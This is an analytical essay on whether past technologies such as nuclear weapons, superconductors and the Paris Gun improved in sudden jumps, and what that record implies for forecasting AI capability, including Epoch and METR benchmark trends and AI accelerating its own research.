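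People often attribute the jump in explosive power to critical mass, the minimum amount of material needed to sustain a nuclear chain reaction. As somebody adds fissile material to a pile, the pile goes quickly from nearly inert to extremely reactive. Grace distinguishes this change from the sudden improvement in the best explosive available to an army. AI Impacts attributes that improvement to the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy. The group would expect a similar jump if people started storing energy in nuclear fuel instead of chemical fuel, even without a comparable threshold.

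Critical mass may still have mattered by making it harder to start with a small, weak bomb. Korzekwa gives another reason there was no poor first version. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly, in secret and with very scarce material, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything. He thinks that without these pressures they would probably have built at least one test device that was useless as a weapon. If he is right, skipping a worse version was partly a choice, and nuclear weapons would have developed more like an ordinary technology if the project had had more time and less secrecy.

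On cost, the case looks very different. AI Impacts compared the price of the same explosive energy from different sources, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more atomic bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| Average atomic bomb by 1946, including development | $111,000 |

AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons delivered more explosive energy per dollar than conventional explosives in the 1940s, let alone discontinuously more. The evidence is weak, because the conventional prices cover only the explosive material while the nuclear ones include the rest of the bomb, and the cost of one more bomb comes from an anecdote. The group considers the finding important because some theories of smooth progress make a much stronger prediction about value for money than about power per kilogram.

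This does not rule out the exception, because generals were buying more than explosive energy. A single aircraft could carry an atomic bomb, while delivering the same energy in conventional bombs would have taken an enormous fleet. Including the cost of the aircraft and their crews could change the comparison a great deal.

After the initial jump, the new physics also led to faster progress. By 1960 the best weapons were about 5 million times as effective as TNT, according to Grace. That is an 1,100-fold gain in 15 years, or a doubling about every 18 months, compared with one every 600 years before the jump.

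### High-temperature superconductors

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first one discovered, mercury, had to be colder than about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). By the mid-1980s, the record was still below 30 kelvin, and physicists thought their theory ruled out anything much higher.

In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts it 26 years ahead of trend. The next year, a related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, reached 93 kelvin. The 58-kelvin gain put it 140 years ahead of the earlier trend of 0.41 kelvin a year.

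Christiano's premise held here, since a worse version did come first. But it came only one year earlier, which was far too little time to prevent a large discontinuity. His premise does not imply any particular interval between the two versions. If the worse version alerts everybody to a new approach, many laboratories will start working on it at once, and the interval may be very short.

The order of discovery may even have been luck. Grace wondered whether there was a good reason the least surprising of the new ceramics came first. She guessed that there are many unremarkable ones, and that a substance becomes famous only if somebody finds it before the more exciting ones. If a laboratory had happened to try YBa₂Cu₃O₇ first, the record would have jumped from below 30 kelvin straight to 93.

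Scientists had studied superconductors for 75 years by then, but they had neglected this new class of material. A ceramic containing oxygen seemed an unlikely place to look, and the supposed limit of 30 kelvin gave researchers little reason to try. Research that focuses almost entirely on known kinds of material can produce smooth progress for decades without making a jump from an unknown kind any less likely.

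The new ceramics also had easy gains, but these soon ran out. The record reached about 125 kelvin by 1988 and passed 130 in 1993. Holm reports on the website Live in the Future that the record at normal atmospheric pressure then stood at 133 kelvin until March 2026, when researchers announced 151. That is a gain of 18 kelvin in 33 years, or about 0.55 a year, close to the pace before 1986.

Nuclear weapons and YBa₂Cu₃O₇ both followed major discoveries in basic science, so such discoveries might make it riskier to extrapolate a trend. Grace's quick estimate was that the twentieth century had about 70 discoveries of similar importance, which means about 3% led to one of these two jumps. The rate must be higher among discoveries with immediate uses, since many of the 70 concerned things like distant stars and gave people no new capability. But penicillin was on the same list, and AI Impacts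 found no jump from it.

### The Paris Gun

In 1918 the German army shelled Paris from about 75 miles away with the largest gun of the First World War. Its shells rose about 25 miles, while the highest earlier shot that AI Impacts knew of had reached about one mile. AI Impacts counts this as a discontinuity in the altitude reached by man-made objects, equal to 227 years of progress at the previous rate.

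The height is plausible. The German army dismantled the guns without handing any over, so their exact capabilities are uncertain, but people in Paris clearly observed the shells arriving. Ignoring air resistance, a shell fired at 45 degrees climbs to a quarter of its range, or about 19 miles here, and a steeper shot goes higher.

The earlier record of one mile is more doubtful. By the same rule, any gun with a range of more than four miles at 45 degrees would have beaten it, and heavy artillery could shoot much farther than that before 1918. So the true jump was probably smaller than the score suggests.

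Grace thinks the gun may have appeared when it did because of unusual demand, rather than because engineers had only just become able to build one. It carried a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. The German army accepted these drawbacks because it wanted to frighten Parisians, but few other customers would have.

Altitude was also a side effect, since the army was paying for range. The smoothing argument applies to attributes that people are trying to improve, so a jump in any other attribute is weak evidence against it.

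The argument that sustained investment smooths progress is useful for forecasting only if we can use it to identify the exceptions in advance. Each exception has a reasonable explanation after the fact: the *Great Eastern* was one man's misjudgement, the George Washington Bridge crossed a river where a bridge was unusually valuable, nuclear weapons relied on new physics, and the Paris Gun had an unusual customer. But nobody following explosives in 1930 could have known that fission would be an exception.

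The intercontinental missile is probably the hardest of the ten large events to reconcile with the idea that sustained investment smooths progress. Both superpowers had funded long-range missiles for about eleven years when the Soviet R-7 flew, and delivering weapons quickly was one of their main reasons for doing so. Speed still jumped because a slow ballistic missile cannot cross an ocean. Forecasters could at least have identified this exception beforehand.

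### Whether money follows smooth progress

Even if well-funded technologies improve more smoothly, the funding may not be the cause. Companies and investors can plan products around predictable improvement, so they may fund technologies that are already improving smoothly. Calculations per dollar, for example, grew quickly and fairly steadily for two decades before Moore's forecast became a target for the chip industry.

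Suppose that 50 technologies naturally improve smoothly and 50 naturally improve in jumps, and that investment has no effect on either. Investors fund 40 of the smooth ones and 10 of the jumpy ones. Jumps then occur in 20% of the funded technologies and 80% of the others. Comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that investment makes jumps much rarer.

For some forecasts, it hardly matters whether investment causes smooth progress or only follows it. Someone predicting next year's flash memory only needs to know that technologies with long, smooth records and steady budgets tend to stay smooth. The question matters far more when a government or an industry suddenly spends a fortune on a technology with an erratic record or none at all. If investment causes smoothness, the new funding should gradually make progress steadier. Otherwise, progress will probably stay as erratic as before,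 and it may also be faster.

Both explanations can be true. Steady progress may attract investment, which pays for engineers to work on more parts at once and makes progress steadier still.

Another objection is that investment may leave good ideas undiscovered. A firm that has to sell a better product every year will put most of its money into the approach that already works. The more successful that approach is, the harder it is to justify spending on an unproven alternative. A neglected alternative might then let somebody leap past the whole industry. The DeepMind researchers accept part of this, saying that their argument may not apply after a large enough change of approach, which could create an entirely new set of problems and a different rate of progress.

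Disk makers, by contrast, knew about heat-assisted recording for decades and worked on it while selling the older kind of drive. When it finally reached the market, it was only a few years ahead of a slow trend. A rich industry can afford to investigate several alternatives, and each one it investigates leaves fewer surprises for outsiders. The new superconductors were a surprise because hardly anyone had thought they were possible. So how widely researchers spread their money is probably a better guide to whether progress will be smooth than total spending is, although budgets can't be used to estimate how many good ideas nobody has had yet.

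### The evidence so far, and a better test

The DeepMind researchers point out that their argument can be checked against history, since it requires only that people were trying hard to improve the metric. They cite the AI Impacts survey, but it included many metrics that few people were trying to improve, and it did not test the effect of effort. Their description of the survey as a search for rapid progress "on metrics that people were optimizing for" is therefore too generous.

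The survey contains some indirect evidence for the smoothing argument, since product features jumped far more often than measures of overall performance. Trends in object size were among the jumpiest, averaging more than five discontinuities each. Customers rarely want size for its own sake, so this pattern roughly fits the argument.

However, importance to the customer is only a rough stand-in for investment. Overall performance also combines more parts than a single feature does, so it might improve more smoothly even with little investment.

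A direct test of whether sustained investment smooths progress would start with a list of metrics chosen without knowing whether they jumped. For each metric, researchers would need yearly figures for how much money was spent, or how many people worked, on improving it. These figures would have to come from before any jump, because breakthroughs attract funding, and they would have to be specific to the metric. A steel company's research budget, for example, is a poor measure of the effort to build longer bridges.

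A test of whether investment smooths progress would have to compare metrics that improve at similar rates. Money tends to go into fast-moving fields, where a jump equal to a hundred years of progress at the previous rate is almost impossible. Metrics in well-funded fields would therefore show fewer large jumps even if investment had no smoothing effect. One solution is to measure each jump against the metric's usual volatility as well as in years of progress.

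The sample would have to be large. Suppose well-funded metrics had large jumps at a rate of 0.1% a year, the average that AI Impacts found across its survey. If we followed 100 of them for 50 years each, we would expect about five jumps, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 4%. Seeing so few would be fairly good evidence that large jumps are rarer when people invest steadily. With only 20 metrics, we would expect one jump, and finding none would be unsurprising.

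Even that result would not show whether the money caused the smoothness. To find out, researchers would need cases where funding changed for reasons unrelated to the technology's prospects, such as a war or a change of government. The cuts to disk research in the 2010s would not qualify, because they came as flash was taking customers away from disks.

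## How far the record carries over to AI

AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on improving their models, so AI looks like the kind of technology that should improve without large jumps. So far it mostly has. The biggest step on one broad index of AI ability put the record less than two years ahead of its trend, well short of the ten years that count as even a moderate discontinuity. But the pace of progress then more than doubled, and a smooth index doesn't show when AI will be able to do a particular job.

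### The continuity assumption

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes the inference from history most explicitly. The Google DeepMind researchers assume that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data. If so, a company can test its safety measures on today's models, extrapolate to the next few generations, and leave the safety of far more capable systems for later. If AI could instead go in one step from a chatbot to a system that makes all human work obsolete, they think they would very likely miss some major problem.

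The case for smooth AI progress allows for occasional jumps in narrow skills, because a model's other weaknesses would still limit what it could do. But it has to rule out a model suddenly going from failing at many tasks to doing them all reliably.

They base their starting estimate on history, crediting Grace with the conclusion that the base rate for a jump in AI is "relatively low". That is a fair description of the survey's yearly rate of about 0.1% per trend, but it less obviously fits the finding that a third of trends had a large, robust jump at some point.

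The dates are a bigger problem than the wording. AI Impacts last substantially updated its main page on the survey in April 2020, before OpenAI released GPT-3. The survey's two AI series end in 2012 and 2018, so it doesn't cover the large language models that mainly concern the DeepMind researchers.

Another difference is that the AI Impacts survey measured jumps in calendar years, while the continuity assumption is about how ability changes with inputs, regardless of calendar time. A surge in spending can therefore cause a jump by the survey's measure without breaking the assumption. A major new idea in a year of budget cuts could break the assumption even if the calendar trend stayed smooth. So the historical record doesn't directly test the assumption it is supposed to support.

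AI's inputs have also grown unusually fast. The DeepMind researchers cite estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. At their fastest, solar installations grew 1.5-fold a year and mobile phone adoption twofold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Because AI funding is growing rapidly as well as being sustained, technologies with steady budgets are only a partial guide to AI.

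### Which past cases resemble AI

In a series of online discussions in 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about how far the historical record carries over to AI. They mostly agreed about the history but disagreed about which parts of it AI would resemble.

Christiano compares AI with other technologies that many people are paying to improve. If a slightly worse version usually comes first, as he assumes, weaker systems will already be changing the economy by the time a transformative one arrives. His 2018 essay therefore forecasts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires 19% a year, so people would have several years of extraordinary growth as a warning.

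The way AI companies work fits his premise well. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists 13 successive record holders from three competing companies on its index between September 2024 and June 2026. A new model set the record about every seven or eight weeks, and customers could use most of these models soon after their release.

Yudkowsky's central example is human evolution. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet humans have reached the Moon while chimpanzees have developed none of the technology needed to get there. Brain size might have grown smoothly while the abilities it produced changed dramatically. If general intelligence has a threshold like this, we can learn little from a long record of slightly better products about what happens once AI crosses it.

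In response to the economic forecast, he also argued that regulation and slow-moving firms could limit AI's effect on world output, while AI research needs few of the permissions required to build houses or treat patients. An AI might then become good enough to improve itself before any warning sign appeared in economic growth.

Christiano responds to the evolutionary example by arguing that evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology. Chimpanzees were under little pressure to improve at it, so a small change in that direction could bring a huge gain. AI companies, however, are working directly on the abilities that customers want. This is a good reply if companies are working on everything that matters, but they may be neglecting something important without knowing it.

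The DeepMind researchers partly concede this point. They accept that a radically different training method could be a discontinuous improvement on the existing one, although they think this unlikely. They also expect the success of today's methods to draw money away from alternatives, but note that rising costs give companies a reason to look for something cheaper. The smooth record of current methods is weak evidence about an idea nobody has had yet, since superconductors also improved fairly smoothly before the sudden jump in 1986.

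Christiano and Yudkowsky found few forecasts on which they clearly disagreed. One was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the standard in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability, someone who had thought the two equally reliable should now favour him by about two to one. That is a modest update, and it is evidence about how fast AI improves at mathematics more than about whether progress jumps. The larger dispute is still open, because progress that has been smooth so far could still jump at a later threshold.

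### Chess and image recognition

AI Impacts examined two older measures of AI. The first was the rating of the best chess program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. Between 1984 and 2018, that rating never jumped by more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Computers overtook the best human players during that period without any unusual jump in their ratings.

The second was the share of images that programs labelled incorrectly in the ImageNet competition. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won by a wide margin, which led much of the field to switch to neural networks. The winning error rate had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet reduced it to 16.4%. At the earlier rate of 2.4 percentage points a year, that improvement would have taken almost four years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of trend.

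AI Impacts found no ten-year discontinuity for AlexNet either, whether it used the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse, but it had only two earlier results from which to estimate the trend. The case is more useful as an example of a fairly small jump with large consequences. AlexNet mattered because it showed researchers which method to work on, which its score on one test could not measure.

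### The first reasoning models

Epoch AI combines scores from many standard tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI scores o1-preview at 135.8.

To measure the jump, we can start with GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130 in June 2024. The record had risen by 3.8 points in 1.27 years, or 3 points a year. The next 5.8 points would have taken 1.9 years at that rate. Subtracting the 0.2 years that passed leaves o1-preview about 1.7 years ahead of trend. (OpenAI released the slightly higher-scoring o1-mini on the same day, and it was about two years ahead.)

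This estimate is fragile. Epoch's 90% interval for o1-preview runs from 132.2 to 139.3, and that range alone would allow an estimate anywhere from six months to nearly three years. Epoch's own trend line for the older kind of model rises about 6 points a year, and o1-preview was only half a year ahead of it. GPT-4 had also been about half a year ahead of the line, so any rate measured from GPT-4 comes out low.

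The first reasoning models scored within the range that Epoch calculates for the next record on the older trend. The full version of o1, released that December, scored 142.7, above the top of the range at about 139.

o1-preview scored about 3 points above Epoch's line, but the faster pace that followed mattered much more. Since September 2024 the record has risen by about 14 points a year. A forecaster who treated o1-preview's score as a one-off jump and then added 6 points a year would have predicted about 146 for June 2026. The record was 162.5, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so ignoring the change of pace would have caused an error of about 16 points.

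Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight possible curves fit four measures of AI ability. On three of the measures, one line for older models and another for reasoning models fit best. There was a one-off jump between the two lines, and the second was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, which allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of earlier data and could have missed it. The three measures that showed acceleration lean heavily towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and companies can train models on the results.

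The timing of the change is less clear. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and that METR's measure of task length began growing 40% faster in October. Epoch AI puts the index's rise at about 8 points a year before April and 15 after, but warns that its estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. If the April date is right, reasoning models can't have started the acceleration, although they may have kept it going.

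Progress since then has been steady. All 13 record holders up to June 2026 were within two months of Epoch's line. Some of that closeness is automatic, because Epoch fitted the line to those same models.

### Why ten years is a poor yardstick

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need to do them. On its best-known chart, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time doubled roughly every four months. The table shows how large a jump would have to be to equal ten years of progress at recent rates.

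| Measure | Recent pace | Ten years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year | 140 points |
| Task length | Doubles every four months | A billionfold |
| Computing power for the largest training runs | Fourfold a year | A millionfold |

The weakest model in Epoch's table scores 54 and the strongest 162, so a jump of 140 points would exceed the entire range. To make a ten-year jump, an AI that could do one-hour tasks would have to advance to tasks needing a billion hours, or about half a million years of full-time work. The absence of ten-year jumps in AI is therefore almost guaranteed, and is very weak evidence about whether a sudden advance could surprise people.

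The field is also too young for the test, because Epoch's record of leading models starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, and a trend of less than four years is too short for judging ten years of progress. For AI, it would be more useful to measure jumps in months of progress and compare them with the usual scatter around the trend.

Even the shorter comparison requires tests that are hard enough. METR said in May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Once a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, the test can't distinguish a small improvement from a large one. Adding harder tasks solves the problem, but the new test may itself cause a jump in the record.

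In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time horizon measurements. The new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is now doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that the trend is continuing or speeding up slightly rather than jumping.

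### Why narrow tests jump

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The best score was 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September under the foundation's standard conditions. On Epoch's broad index, Claude Opus 5 was about a point below the existing record.

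A narrow test can rise this abruptly even when ability improves at a constant pace. Epoch's mathematics index uses a standard formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))*

Here *a* controls how sharply the chance rises as ability passes the question's difficulty. In an invented example, *a* is 1 and ability rises by 2 units every year. One test contains only questions of difficulty 0. A broader score averages that test with an easier one (difficulty −4) and a harder one (difficulty 4).

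| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Single test | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Average of three tests | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% |

The score on the single test rises by 76 percentage points in the two years after year 2, then nearly stops rising. The average score rises by about 17 points every year. Test designers often choose questions that current models fail, so scores on a new test usually start at the bottom of the steep part of the curve.

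Scoring rules can make the rise even steeper. If a task counts as complete only when all ten of its steps are right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 60% of the time. The DeepMind researchers cite work that attributes most of the apparent sudden abilities of language models to scoring rules like this one. They found only a few tasks on which a model went from guessing to scoring over 90% in one generation, and their two examples each involved about ten times as much computing power. They also cite a study that extrapolated performance on broad collections of tests across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points.

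But they also see a weakness in this defence. Smooth progress on the individual steps doesn't help someone who needs the whole task done. A security team, for example, cares whether an AI can complete an attack. Researchers may also identify the smooth measure only after the jump has happened. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in May 2026 that AI's performance on its cyber tasks was running ahead of the earlier trend, so a broad index could have given a security team too slow a forecast.

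### AI that speeds up its own research

As AI takes over more of the work of improving AI, progress could feed on itself. The DeepMind researchers describe this with a model from economics:

*growth rate of efficiency = constant × research effort^λ ÷ efficiency^β*

Efficiency is how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. λ describes how much extra research effort helps, and β describes how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, every doubling of efficiency also doubles the research effort. Progress then speeds up if λ ÷ β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

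If β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, then with a ratio of 1.2 the second takes ten and a half months, later ones are shorter still, and the formula reaches infinity in under eight years. With a ratio of 0.83, the second doubling takes thirteen and a half months and progress keeps slowing. The best estimate for computer chess is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a ratio above 1 is still possible. For several other kinds of software, the median estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. The model overestimates progress by leaving out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and underestimates it by leaving out any growth in the number of chips.

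None of this would violate the continuity assumption, because the DeepMind researchers count the AI's own research as an input. That makes the assumption easier to defend but less reassuring, since people and governments still have to respond in calendar time. The researchers respond that AI would have to help with safety work too.

Some of this acceleration may already have begun. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR very tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster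 growth in training computation was not the cause.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the benchmark index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

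Epoch's public scores suggest another partial explanation. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, then by 22 a year until it took the overall record in June 2026. But Anthropic started that second period 3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5, so some of its acceleration was catching up. The overall record kept rising at about 14 points a year. METR's data included unreleased models, which may explain the difference. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but that the internal models make this reading hard to sustain.

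Even if METR is right, a doubled pace would count as only a small discontinuity. After a year, Anthropic's models would be one year ahead of their old trend, so a forecaster waiting for a ten-year jump would have no reason to react.

### Smooth scores and sudden consequences

Steady progress in chess can look abrupt to someone who cares only about who wins a match. Suppose a program starts 50 rating points below the world champion and gains 50 points a year. Its chance of winning a 100-game match without draws is about 6% at first. Two years later, it is 50 points above the champion and its chance is about 91%.

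Real jobs are harder to forecast because nobody has a rating for them. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November update, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tested six models on its own work that month and found that none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that task lengths measured inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

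These results are a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of usefulness. They are weaker evidence that the effects of AI will arrive gradually. If poor judgement keeps AI from doing a whole job, gains in speed and technical skill will have little effect on that job until its judgement is good enough. Those gains could then all take effect at once, as the speed of aeroplanes did when they gained enough range to cross the Atlantic. The DeepMind researchers consider such thresholds the best argument for future jumps, but expect them to matter little because other fields have had thresholds too, and jumps have still been rare. Yet the telegraph, the transatlantic flight and the missile all crossed thresholds, and all are among the ten events behind the large, robust discontinuities in AI Impacts' survey.

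The history of other technologies and AI's own record both support extending the trend to forecast a broad index over the next few months. Epoch AI's range for the next record at the start of 2027 is 166 to 176. Epoch has since changed how it calculates the index, so later scores may not be directly comparable.

Over three years, the pace matters far more than the scatter around the line. The index would gain 18 points at 6 points a year, 42 at 14, and 84 at 28. Its pace roughly doubled in 2024, and one leading company's pace may have doubled again since, so a forecaster should take all three rates seriously. Predicting when AI will take over a particular kind of work also requires knowing which missing ability is holding it back and how fast that ability is improving, which a forecaster can't learn from a base rate for ships and bridges.
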